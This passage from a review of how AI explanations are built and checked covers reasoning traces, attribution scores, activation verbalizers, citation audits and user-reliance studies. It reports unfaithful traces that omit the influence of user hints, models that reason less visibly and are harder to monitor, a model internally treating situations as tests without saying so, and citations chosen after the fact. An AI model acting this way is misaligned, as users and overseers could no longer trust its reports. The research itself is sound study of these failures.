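unrecorded = *f* · (1 − *v*)

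where *f* is the share of answers that follow the preference and *v* is the share of those whose trace records the decision. If half the answers follow the preference and 40% of their traces record it, then 0.5 × 0.6, or 30% of all answers, take the user's side with nothing in the trace to show why.

Some of these answers may have matched the preference by coincidence. The researchers reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without the information. With a second judge model, disclosure rates were higher for every model, but the main pattern was the same. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap, and asking them to name their sources narrowed it for only seven models. For the Qwen 3.5 models, the gap narrowed mostly because they disclosed information in the user's message less often.

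Outside researchers have a harder time studying the strongest commercial models because they cannot see the raw traces. Davies and Bearman reviewed the companies' own reports up to October 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's traces were substantially less useful for monitoring than those of earlier models, and that the model could do many more tasks without a trace. If a model can solve a problem without writing steps, the steps it does write are weaker evidence of how it solved the problem. Anthropic's tests still find unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors but that its traces were still readable and informative. The companies use different tests, so these reports cannot show whose traces are the most faithful.

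### Which format helps people find mistakes

Even a faithful trace is of little use if people cannot find the mistakes in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six trace formats on 50 participants recruited through class announcements at the researchers' university. The problems were arithmetic exercises, logic puzzles and questions that required facts from several texts. GPT-5 worked through each problem in all six formats, and the researchers kept only the 27 problems it answered correctly in every format. For nine of these, they inserted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, into some of the traces.

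Each participant worked on three problems of one type and saw each problem in all six formats. They identified the important steps in one problem, looked for errors in another, and rated how much they would rely on the reasoning in the third. A false alarm is a report of an error in a correct trace. An error counts as located if the participant picked the step that contained it.

| Format | What the reader sees | Preferred overall | False alarms | Errors located |
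|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard I/O | A direct answer, with no request for steps | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | Plain steps in order | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Self-consistency | One of five attempts that reached the majority answer, with the level of agreement | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan-and-Solve | A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Least-to-Most | Smaller questions, answered one after another | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
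| Buffer of Thoughts | A general template, then its application to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The most popular format, Plan-and-Solve, was among the worst for finding errors. Sixteen participants chose it as the best format for confidence in a decision, and only four chose the plain steps. Participants did recognize some strengths of the plain steps. They rated this format the easiest to understand and the most reliable, and they named it most often as the one that made errors easy to detect.

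Lim and colleagues conclude that simpler traces support checking better than structured ones. Their results for Least-to-Most only partly fit this conclusion. Participants raised the most false alarms with that format, but they located 90.5% of its errors, almost as many as with plain steps. The two structured formats in which participants had trouble locating errors both put an outline before the actual work, so the outline may be more of a problem than structure itself.

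The study is small. Each participant looked for errors in each format once, so a format received at most 50 judgments, divided between correct and faulty traces. False-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would fit two and five mistakes in 26 judgments, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% of errors located is less likely to be chance, but both figures come from only six problems, because the researchers could not insert errors into most formats of the factual questions. All the traces came from one model, and they also differed in length and wording. Real errors are often messier than one wrong number in an otherwise correct solution, and people outside a university class may read the traces differently.

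### Why a tidy plan is hard to check

The experiment did not test why plans did worse, but one plausible reason is that readers who agree with a plan check the calculation less carefully. Suppose a model works out the price of twelve chairs at $40 each with a 10% discount. It correctly plans to multiply the price by the number of chairs and then subtract the discount. It then writes that 12 × 40 is 480 and that 10% off leaves 442, when it should be 432. A reader who has just agreed with the plan may miss the error. A reader shown plain steps has no plan to agree with and goes straight to the calculation.

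A plan also gives the reader more to compare, because each step of the execution has to match a line of the plan. A harmless difference in wording can look like a mistake, which might explain some of the false alarms. Lim and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people checked an explanation only when it took little effort.

These problems are likely to be worse when a user approves an agent's plan before the agent acts. The participants in the study could at least see the finished work, whereas a plan has no results to check. For example, a user might ask an agent to cancel the subscriptions they no longer use, and the agent might propose to list the subscriptions, identify the unused ones, cancel them and send a confirmation. Each step seems reasonable, but if the agent counts a photo backup as unused because nobody has opened it for a year, carrying out the approved plan will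 delete the user's photos.

Approval would mean more in this case if it came after the agent had identified the subscriptions but before it cancelled any. The user could then see each subscription's name, when it was last used and what they would lose, and could refuse to let the agent cancel the backup without judging the whole plan. Similarly, the user needs to see the amount of a payment, the recipient of a message or the file to be deleted. A second approval is also worthwhile if the agent departs from the plan or finds something that changes the task. The results of Gema and colleagues are a reason not to rely on the trace for this. An agent gets information from its tools after the user has approved the plan, and the traces recorded the influence of that kind of information least often.

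## Highlights and influence scores computed from the model

Researchers can also investigate a suggestion without asking the model for its reasons. They change the input and record how the output responds, or they read the numbers inside the network while it runs. From these measurements, software computes an attribution for each word or passage of the input, and an interface can highlight the parts with the highest scores. (For an image, the equivalent is a heatmap.)

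Suppose a tenant pastes a lease and an email from the landlord into a chat, asks whether they may move out in March, and gets the answer yes. Highlights could show whether the model based that answer on the lease's break clause, which lets a tenant leave early, or on a friendly remark in the email.

Sun lists five families of methods for scoring text:

| Family | How it scores a part of the input | What it needs |
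|---|---|---|
| Removing or masking | Deletes, hides or replaces the part and measures how the output changes | Repeated queries, at least one per part |
| Gradients | Calculates how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent the part | Access to the weights |
| Local surrogate models, such as LIME | Tries many altered versions of the input and fits a simple formula to the results | Repeated queries |
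| Shapley values | Averages the effect of adding the part to each combination of the other parts | Repeated queries, up to 2ⁿ for *n* parts |
| Attention weights | Reads off how strongly the model draws on the part while it computes the output | Access to the network's internal values |

Methods that only need queries can also work on closed models. They require the probability of the answer, but if the provider doesn't reveal it, researchers can estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

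Deleting a word to measure its influence can also change the meaning of the words that remain. Without "not", for example, "the tenant may not sublet" means the opposite. Gradients take little compute, because a single backward pass through the network gives a score for every word, but they measure the effect of a tiny change in the input, not of removing a word. If the model is already almost certain, no tiny change makes much difference, so even the decisive clause can score close to zero.

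Attention weights are hard to use as an explanation of a model's answer. A large model has many sets of them across many layers, and after the first few layers, the numbers at each position already mix information from several words. A high weight also doesn't mean that the information at that position affected the answer.

Scores for single words can miss how words matter in combination. In Sun's example, a model checks a claim about someone called Rodney against a piece of evidence. Separate scores for each word cannot show that the name matters because it appears in both texts. Some methods therefore score pairs or groups of words.

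### Dividing the credit between two passages

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are passages, and the winnings are the model's confidence in its answer. If *v*(*S*) is the confidence when the prompt contains only the passages in the set *S*, the score of passage *i* among *n* passages is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! · (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

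The sum runs over all sets *S* that leave out passage *i*. The right-hand bracket is the confidence gained by adding the passage to a set, and the fraction is the weight of that set. The result is the passage's average contribution over all possible orders of adding the passages one by one.

Let A be the break clause and B the landlord's email. Suppose the model's confidence that the tenant may leave is 0.5 with neither passage, 0.7 with A, 0.6 with B and 0.9 with both. Two passages can come in only two orders:

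| Order | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The two Shapley values add up to 0.4, the amount by which the passages together raised the confidence. A simpler method, leave-one-out, removes one passage at a time from the full prompt. Removing A lowers the confidence by 0.3, and removing B lowers it by 0.2. These scores add up to 0.5 because 0.1 of the confidence appears only when both passages are present, and leave-one-out counts it twice. The Shapley values split that 0.1 equally between the two passages.

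Leave-one-out can also give too little credit. If the lease and the email said the same thing, and either one alone raised the confidence from 0.5 to 0.9, removing just one would change nothing, so both would score zero. Their Shapley values would be 0.2 each.

A local surrogate replaces the model with a formula that adds up contributions. Fitted to the four confidences with equal weight, the formula starts at 0.475 and adds 0.25 for A and 0.15 for B. It is off by 0.025 for every measured value because it cannot account for the passages reinforcing each other. LIME gives more weight to the versions closest to the original prompt, so its scores also depend on how it measures closeness.

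Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as the number of passages grows. Twenty passages can form 1,048,576 different prompts, so SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, usually estimates the values from a much smaller number of prompts. Even an exact score shows only how much a passage changed the model's output, so the break clause would get the same 0.25 if it had expired last year.

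### Tracing a sentence in a long answer

A yes-or-no answer has one probability that software can follow. If the tenant asks for a page of advice instead, removing a passage leads the model to write a different page, and there is no obvious way to measure the difference. Researchers can get around this by holding the original answer fixed and calculating how probable it would have been with the altered prompt. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the prompt and the words before it:

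P(answer) = P(*w*₁ | prompt) · P(*w*₂ | prompt, *w*₁) · P(*w*₃ | prompt, *w*₁, *w*₂) · …

The same calculation works for a single sentence. Suppose the answer includes "You must give two months' notice", which has a probability of 0.6 when the prompt contains the whole lease. The probability is still 0.6 without the parking rules but falls to 0.02 without the notice clause, so the software can link the sentence to that clause. To do this, the software must supply the sentence and get the model's probability for it, which is easy with an open-weight model but often impossible with a closed one.

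The method can understate the prompt's influence on later sentences in the answer. Suppose the fourth sentence gives 31 January as the tenant's deadline for writing to leave at the end of March. That date also comes from the notice clause, but the two months' notice is already in the first sentence. With the earlier sentences held fixed, the model can work out the date without the clause, so the clause gets a low score. Scoring individual words is also impractical for long texts, since a prompt of 2,000 words and an answer of 300 make 600,000 pairs.

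Scoring whole passages is more manageable. In *Explaining the role of evidence in data-driven fact-checking*, Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) adapted LIME and SHAP to score the pieces of evidence behind a verdict, using five fact-checking systems and four datasets. For systems that suited this kind of test, the scores often showed the role of the evidence better than the systems' built-in explanations did. But these systems give a verdict on a claim, which is easier to explain than a page of advice.

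A trace of this kind shows which passage influenced a sentence, whereas a citation shows where the reader can check that sentence. These can be different passages. For example, a landlord's confident but mistaken email may well influence the model's advice without supporting it.

### Turning internal activity into text

The attributions described so far concern the input, but other tools describe what happens inside the model. At each point in a text, a model represents its internal state as an activation, a long list of numbers that people cannot read. *LatentQA* trains a second language model to answer open-ended questions about these activations.

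In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced a method that needs no examples of correct descriptions. It uses two copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation and describes it in words.
2. The reconstructor sees only this description and tries to rebuild the activation.
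3. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

Training minimizes the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared distance between the original activation *h* and the rebuilt one *ĥ*. The test is indirect because, as Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so there is no correct description to compare with.

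On three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training. Some included a user's gender or occupation when it could be inferred from context. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method in an audit and found cases in which the model internally represented the situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

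The descriptions are not reliable enough to accept without checking. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), they include false claims about the text the model was reading, and these do not become rarer with training. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, see a deeper problem in that a description can identify an activation without being true. For instance, if the verbalizer always wrote "a ship in harbour" when the model was unsure of its answer, the reconstructor could learn this code and rebuild the activation perfectly. The description would get a perfect score, even though readers could not tell from it that the model was unsure.

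*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence against another objection, that a verbalizer might simply paraphrase the text near the activation. In its experiment, three versions of a model, each with a different word to conceal, received the same text. The verbalizer gave three different answers, which paraphrasing alone cannot explain. It had been trained on the original model, so at least in this case it could also read altered copies it had not been trained on.

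In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) try to reduce invented content by splitting the task in two. Their system first reconstructs the source text from an activation, and then a separate model answers questions about that reconstruction, which people can inspect. The system beat the strongest earlier method by up to 17.1 percentage points at recovering the gist of texts and by up to 9.3 at recovering details. Recovering the text is of little use, though, to a tenant who already has the lease and needs to know how the model interpreted it.

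Anthropic has changed its priorities in light of the promise and limits of such tools. Its interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of the mechanisms of neural networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that this has proved difficult and that the team now favors work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models now reason more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

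Developers, auditors and researchers currently use these tools. Anyone can try some of them on open models through public demonstrations. One is the Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts from a model's intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version of the lens but ask readers to treat it as preliminary. A tenant who asks a chatbot about a lease, however, does not get a readout of its activations with the answer. A monitor may protect the tenant by catching bad behavior, but it doesn't help them judge the advice.

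### Language models as narrators

Managers and auditors use attribution scores, often presented as charts, to review automated recommendations, but many of these charts are hard to read. A SHAP "beeswarm" plot, for instance, uses position and color to show the importance, direction and size of each influence, and how many cases it applies to. Developers can have a language model explain such a chart in words. Unlike a self-explanation, this text is based on measured scores, and readers can compare it with them.

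In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts and heatmaps from seven settings, such as credit risk and faulty circuit boards. Each person saw all seven twice, once with the image alone and once with a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol added, in random order. On five-point scales, the text raised average agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. People who rarely used such charts gained the most.

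The study did not test whether anyone understood the charts better or made better decisions. Participants did not spend significantly longer on pages with the added text, which raises doubts about how closely they read it. The researchers had also told the model to mention any accuracy improvements from the original studies, and the circuit-board explanation reported that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Such a figure could increase readers' trust even if they had learned nothing about the heatmap.

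One way to keep a language model from inventing reasons when it explains a recommendation is to restrict the facts it may use. In *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded LLM Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention*, Leng, Liu and Ruiz built a restaurant recommender that computes weights for similar restaurants and their features. The language model receives only the restaurants and features with the highest scores and writes two or three sentences about them. The system rejects any text that mentions other restaurants or features.

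In an experiment, 1,363 people judged recommendations on behalf of their closest friend. They rated these explanations against several alternatives, including a text based on SHAP scores, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Recommender's own parameters | SHAP-based text |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5.35 | 4.73 |
| Persuasiveness | 5.23 | 4.55 |
| Shows what the recommendation is based on | 5.83 | 5.64 |
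| Helps to evaluate the restaurant | 5.49 | 5.33 |

Only the differences in trust and persuasiveness were statistically significant, so the grounded explanations were more convincing but not clearly more informative. This may be partly because the system chose them using language models' scores on six qualities, including persuasiveness. One of the winning texts urged the reader not to miss the chance to try the restaurant. The restriction also doesn't make an explanation complete, because the narrator never receives the part of the recommender's calculation that uses the network of the user's friends.

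He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, measured people's decisions as well as their ratings. At Delft University of Technology, they had 306 people judge ten loan applications, each with 11 features such as income and credit history. Participants first decided alone and then saw advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group got no explanation. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores, the smallest change that would flip the advice, and a tool for trying out different applicant details. Three other groups got the same material through a chat. One chat followed fixed rules, the second also reminded participants of the features they had considered important, and the third used GPT-4 to answer free-form questions.

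| Interface | Correct self-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 min |
| Rule-based chat | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 min |
| Chat with reminders | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chat | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 min |

Participants kept a right answer against wrong advice (correct self-reliance) significantly less often with every kind of explanation, and less often with the GPT-4 chat than with the dashboard. Of the four groups given explanations, the GPT-4 group was also the worst at naming the features that most influenced the AI's advice. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something in more detail than they do.

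Most of the fall in self-reliance had already occurred with the dashboard, which involved no chat, and the rule-based chat was not significantly worse than the dashboard, so the results do not show that conversation was the main cause. The percentages are also based on few decisions per person, because the AI was wrong on only three of the ten applications. The researchers added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan for the study, so its results are more exploratory. Still, none of the explanations significantly improved accuracy. People with the GPT-4 chat spent almost three times as long on the study as those without explanations, and they were right in 63% of cases, compared with 62%.

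## Sources and evidence that users can open

Unlike stated reasons, reasoning traces and highlights, a source exists outside the model, so users can check a suggestion against a web page or a medical guideline without knowing how the model works. A source only helps if it supports the suggestion and the user reads it, and in practice each condition is often unmet.

### How an answer gets its links

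Assistants that cite sources usually work in three steps:

1. The system looks for relevant text. In the most common set-up, which *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes, it splits documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then fetches the passages closest to the question. An assistant with web access writes search queries instead and reads the pages it finds.
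2. The model receives these texts together with the question and writes an answer. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation.
3. The system attaches links to the answer, either while the model writes it or afterwards.

A model can produce links as part of its text. *CITECHOICE* (2026), an audit of AI search, told its test assistant, in a typical instruction, to cite a source for every factual sentence and use only the sources provided. The system can also add links afterwards by searching for pages that resemble the finished text. Google's Gemini used to do this when users asked it to double-check an answer. It marked a passage in green if Google Search found similar content, but *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* notes that the link did not necessarily lead to the source Gemini had used.

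The links are also not a complete list of what the system read. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites research showing that the pages an assistant visits can differ from the pages it cites.

### Citation precision and recall

Two scores describe how well the links support an answer. Citation precision is the share of links that support the claim they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims that have adequate support from their links. Suppose a traveller asks what an airline owes them for a cancelled flight, and the assistant makes five claims:

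| Claim in the answer | Links | Support on the linked pages |
|---|---|---|
| The airline must offer a refund or another flight | A | Full |
| It must provide meals during a long wait | B and C | Full on both |
| It owes €400 and must pay within 14 days | D | Only for the €400 |
| It owes nothing extra if a storm was the cause | E | None (the page is about lost luggage) |
| The traveller has two years to claim | None | None |

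Three of the five links fully support their claims, so precision is 60%. Two of the five claims have full support, so recall is 40%. If partial support is enough, link D also counts, and precision rises to 80% and recall to 60%.

Either score can look good when the links are of little use. An assistant that links one safe claim and leaves the rest without links has a precision of 100%. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* is in a coma. The answer has five links on the words "novel" and "the choice" but none on "three months", the only part the user asked about.

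The scores also depend on the judge, which is usually another language model. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI research assistants, has its judge accept a reference when only the title is available, provided the title suggests that the paper is relevant. An assistant can therefore score well without the judge having compared its claims with the papers it cites.

### Supporting a claim and being the source of it

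A page can support a claim that the model did not get from it. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. It can answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite whichever retrieved document agrees. The citation is correct, and the user can check it, but it is unfaithful because the document did not influence the answer. They consider a citation faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and causally affected it.

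In one test, researchers added a short phrase from a model's answer to a passage that the model had not cited for that statement, then asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, Command R+, which its developer had trained for this kind of work, moved its citation to the altered passage in up to 57% of cases.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and counted every case. In one of them, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still available. The model's citations changed in this way for 9% to 15%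 of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful, which is unsurprising because the reward did not depend on which passage an agent cited. Research on the internal mechanism of citation fits these results. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss found in *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) that whether a model attaches a citation is separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

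A user who only wants to know whether a claim is true can read the cited page. Whether the assistant based its answer on that page matters more to an organization that relies on its own documents. A clinic, for example, might replace an old guideline and expect its assistant's advice to change. If the assistant answers from memory and then looks for a passage with matching words, it may keep giving the old advice with a link to the new guideline.

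### What audits have found

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, suggests asking whether each cited source exists, supports the claim, and is good enough for the user's purpose.

Models that write references from memory can cite sources that don't exist. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a test on orthopaedic guidelines, only 49.34% of the references had entirely correct bibliographic details. A small typing error counted the same as an invented title, so the figure doesn't show how many of the cited articles didn't exist. Retrieval mostly solves this problem because the system links to documents it has found.

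Providing evidence that supports the claim is harder. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models 222 questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. The models had to follow each claim with a word-for-word quote, so that a clinician could check it without opening another document. A judge model decided whether the quotes supported every part of the claim, then looked for any missing evidence in the guideline sections that the tested model had read.

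| Model | Claims with a genuine quote | Claims fully supported by their quotes | Claims fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of the shortfall among the stronger models came from quotes that covered only part of a claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 recommended 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Its quote confirmed the dose and the purpose but did not mention the twelfth week. Longer sentences had less complete support, but Claude Opus 5 also did worse than GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length. Asking for quotes that covered every point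 helped most models but did not close the gap.

These conditions were favorable because the researchers had derived the questions from the guidelines and knew the answers were there. The results also show only whether a reader can verify a claim, not whether it is correct, since a fully supported claim may be wrong if the guideline is out of date and a correct claim may be poorly quoted. *Do ChatGPT and Gemini Provide Appropriate Recommendations for Anterior Cruciate Ligament*, a much smaller study of knee injuries, found a better result for Gemini, with 23 of its 25 citations of medical articles properly supporting the claim. ChatGPT cited nothing.

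*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) is the largest recent audit of AI search. AI Overviews are the summaries that Google places above its search results. The researchers collected 7,583 of them in March and April 2026, split them into claims and compared 98,020 claims with the cited pages. They found 11.0% of the claims unsupported. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with each other on 1.4%. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. The cited pages supported 94.8% of health claims, which was better than average.

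The true rate may be lower than 11.0%. Xu and colleagues could not read the social media and video pages that some overviews cited. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather claims probably also failed because the forecast changed before the researchers saved the page.

The same data look worse when counted by answer, because only 41.9% of the overviews had support for every claim. The median overview contains 12 claims. If each claim had an independent 89% chance of being supported, about a quarter of 12-claim overviews would be fully supported (0.89¹² ≈ 0.25). The actual share is higher partly because unsupported claims cluster in certain overviews. Auditing the same system by answer will therefore give a much higher failure rate than auditing it by claim.

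The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 factual questions and found unsupported facts in about half of the answers. Search Engine Land reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Over the same period, according to The Decoder, the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%, which made correct answers harder to check.

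Other products have similar problems. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union and led by the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. DW, one of the broadcasters, reports that 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied "deep research" agents, which read many pages and write long reports, and found in *DeepTRACE* that the listed sources failed to support large fractions of the agents' statements.

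A page can support a claim and still be a poor basis for a decision. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* examined 3,081 links in Copilot's answers about dietary supplements and classified 72.7% as unverified sources, mostly blogs and other unregulated medical sites. Citation precision would not detect this problem, because a blog that promotes a supplement may fully support the claim.

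### What links do to people's decisions

In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors said that checking a model's references made them feel more secure. Kim and colleagues tested whether links lead to better decisions in the experiment that produced the flawed explanation about water in the skin and lungs. The 308 participants, all adults in the United States, each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers. They had help from a fictional model called Theta, but did not know that it was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. Theta's answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

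Because each question has only two options, the formula for joint accuracy applies directly. The right-hand column shows what the same behavior would produce with a model that is right 90% of the time.

| Theta's answer came with | Followed when correct | Followed when wrong | Accuracy in the experiment | Accuracy with a 90% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
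| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links only | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. With links alone, people followed more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of the protection against wrong answers. Links alone gave the best accuracy in the experiment, but the combination would do better with a model that is right more than about 57% of the time, because it leads people to reject fewer correct answers.

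The researchers deliberately chose hard questions. In a pilot study, fewer than half of the participants answered each one correctly, which is worse than guessing. The wrong answer therefore often seemed more natural, and people who saw neither an explanation nor links followed Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Overreliance is probably less common on questions where people's intuitions are better.

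The links were also better than many in real products. Kim and colleagues found that they all led to real and relevant pages, which tended to be accurate even when Theta was wrong. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, and only 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still usually followed its answer, but they gave the right answer in 37.0% of cases, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not open any. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may come from other differences between those who did and those who didn't.

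### Contradictions as a warning sign

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but the populations it then listed, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. Participants followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

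This suggests that some people read explanations closely enough to notice a contradiction, but most still followed the answer. The comparison is weaker than the one for links because the contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. Users also can't rely on contradictions to reveal errors, because a model could become more consistent without getting more answers right.

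### Evidence inside the page

People might click so little because they don't want to check, or because links make checking too much work. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made checking easier in *Show me the evidence*. In their experiment, 208 people each judged an AI's fact-checks of eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. They saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could click to reveal two documents on the same page. They then chose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research", within a limit of five minutes per claim.

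One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty based on agreements and conflicts in the evidence, and a third saw neither. The results were very different from those for links. Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants used the AI's verdict in 73.4% of cases when it was correct and in 35.7% when it was wrong. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to these rates.

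Without an explanation, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% of those who saw an explanation of uncertainty and 57% of those who saw an explanation of the verdict. Kim and colleagues also found a drop, but it was small and not statistically significant. People seem to treat an explanation partly as a replacement for the evidence. Warren and colleagues found no sign that this led to worse decisions, perhaps because their explanations quoted the documents and people could compare the two.

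The experiment does not prove that evidence prevents overreliance, because every group had access to evidence. Its 35.7% is also not comparable with the 68.2% from Kim and colleagues, whose participants had to pick an answer. In this experiment, someone who doubted the AI could choose "Do more research" instead.

The two studies may also disagree less about explanations than they appear to. In Warren and colleagues' study, participants who saw an explanation of the verdict used wrong verdicts 4.0 percentage points more often than those who saw none. In Kim and colleagues' study, the corresponding difference without links was 4.6 points. Warren and colleagues had about 70 people in each group, enough to detect a medium-sized effect but too few to reliably detect one this small.

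The difference in how often people opened the evidence is too large to dismiss in this way. The most obvious explanation is effort. A link opens a whole web page that the reader has to search for the relevant sentence, while the fact-checking study showed its documents next to the claim and referred to them by number in its explanations. Another possible reason is that Warren and colleagues hid the names of the sources. A participant who sees a link to the CIA's World Factbook may feel reassured without opening it, but someone who sees only "Evidence 1" has to read the text to judge it. Some participants judged the text by looking for statistics, which they took as a sign of a respectable source.

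The wording of the task probably explains less. In early trials, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true or false and set no time limit, and people often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI. They introduced the new wording and the time limit to draw attention back to the AI, so these changes are unlikely to have increased reading. Fact-checking may have felt more important than answering trivia questions, but Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people opened only about 7% of links on health questions. Because the two experiments differ in many ways, measuring the effect of placement would require a study that gave people the same task with either links or embedded documents.

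A short quote next to each claim would further reduce the effort of checking, but it would also make the choice of quote more important. Among the models that quoted reliably in Zhang and colleagues' audit, the quotes fully supported between a third and just under four-fifths of the claims. A doctor who checked the advice on aspirin against its quote would find the right dose but could easily miss that the quote didn't support starting in the twelfth week.

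## Telling users how sure the model is

Users rarely have time to check every claim in an answer. Confidence scores could help them decide which claims to check first, but only if incorrect claims tend to get lower scores and users understand what the scores mean.

### Where a confidence score comes from

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, or piece of text, so software can use these probabilities to measure the model's confidence in its answer. For multiple-choice questions, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) scales the probabilities of the letters A to D so that they add up to 1. If A has a probability of 0.48, the other three letters have 0.32 in total, and other tokens have the remaining 0.20, the confidence in A is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.32) = 0.60.

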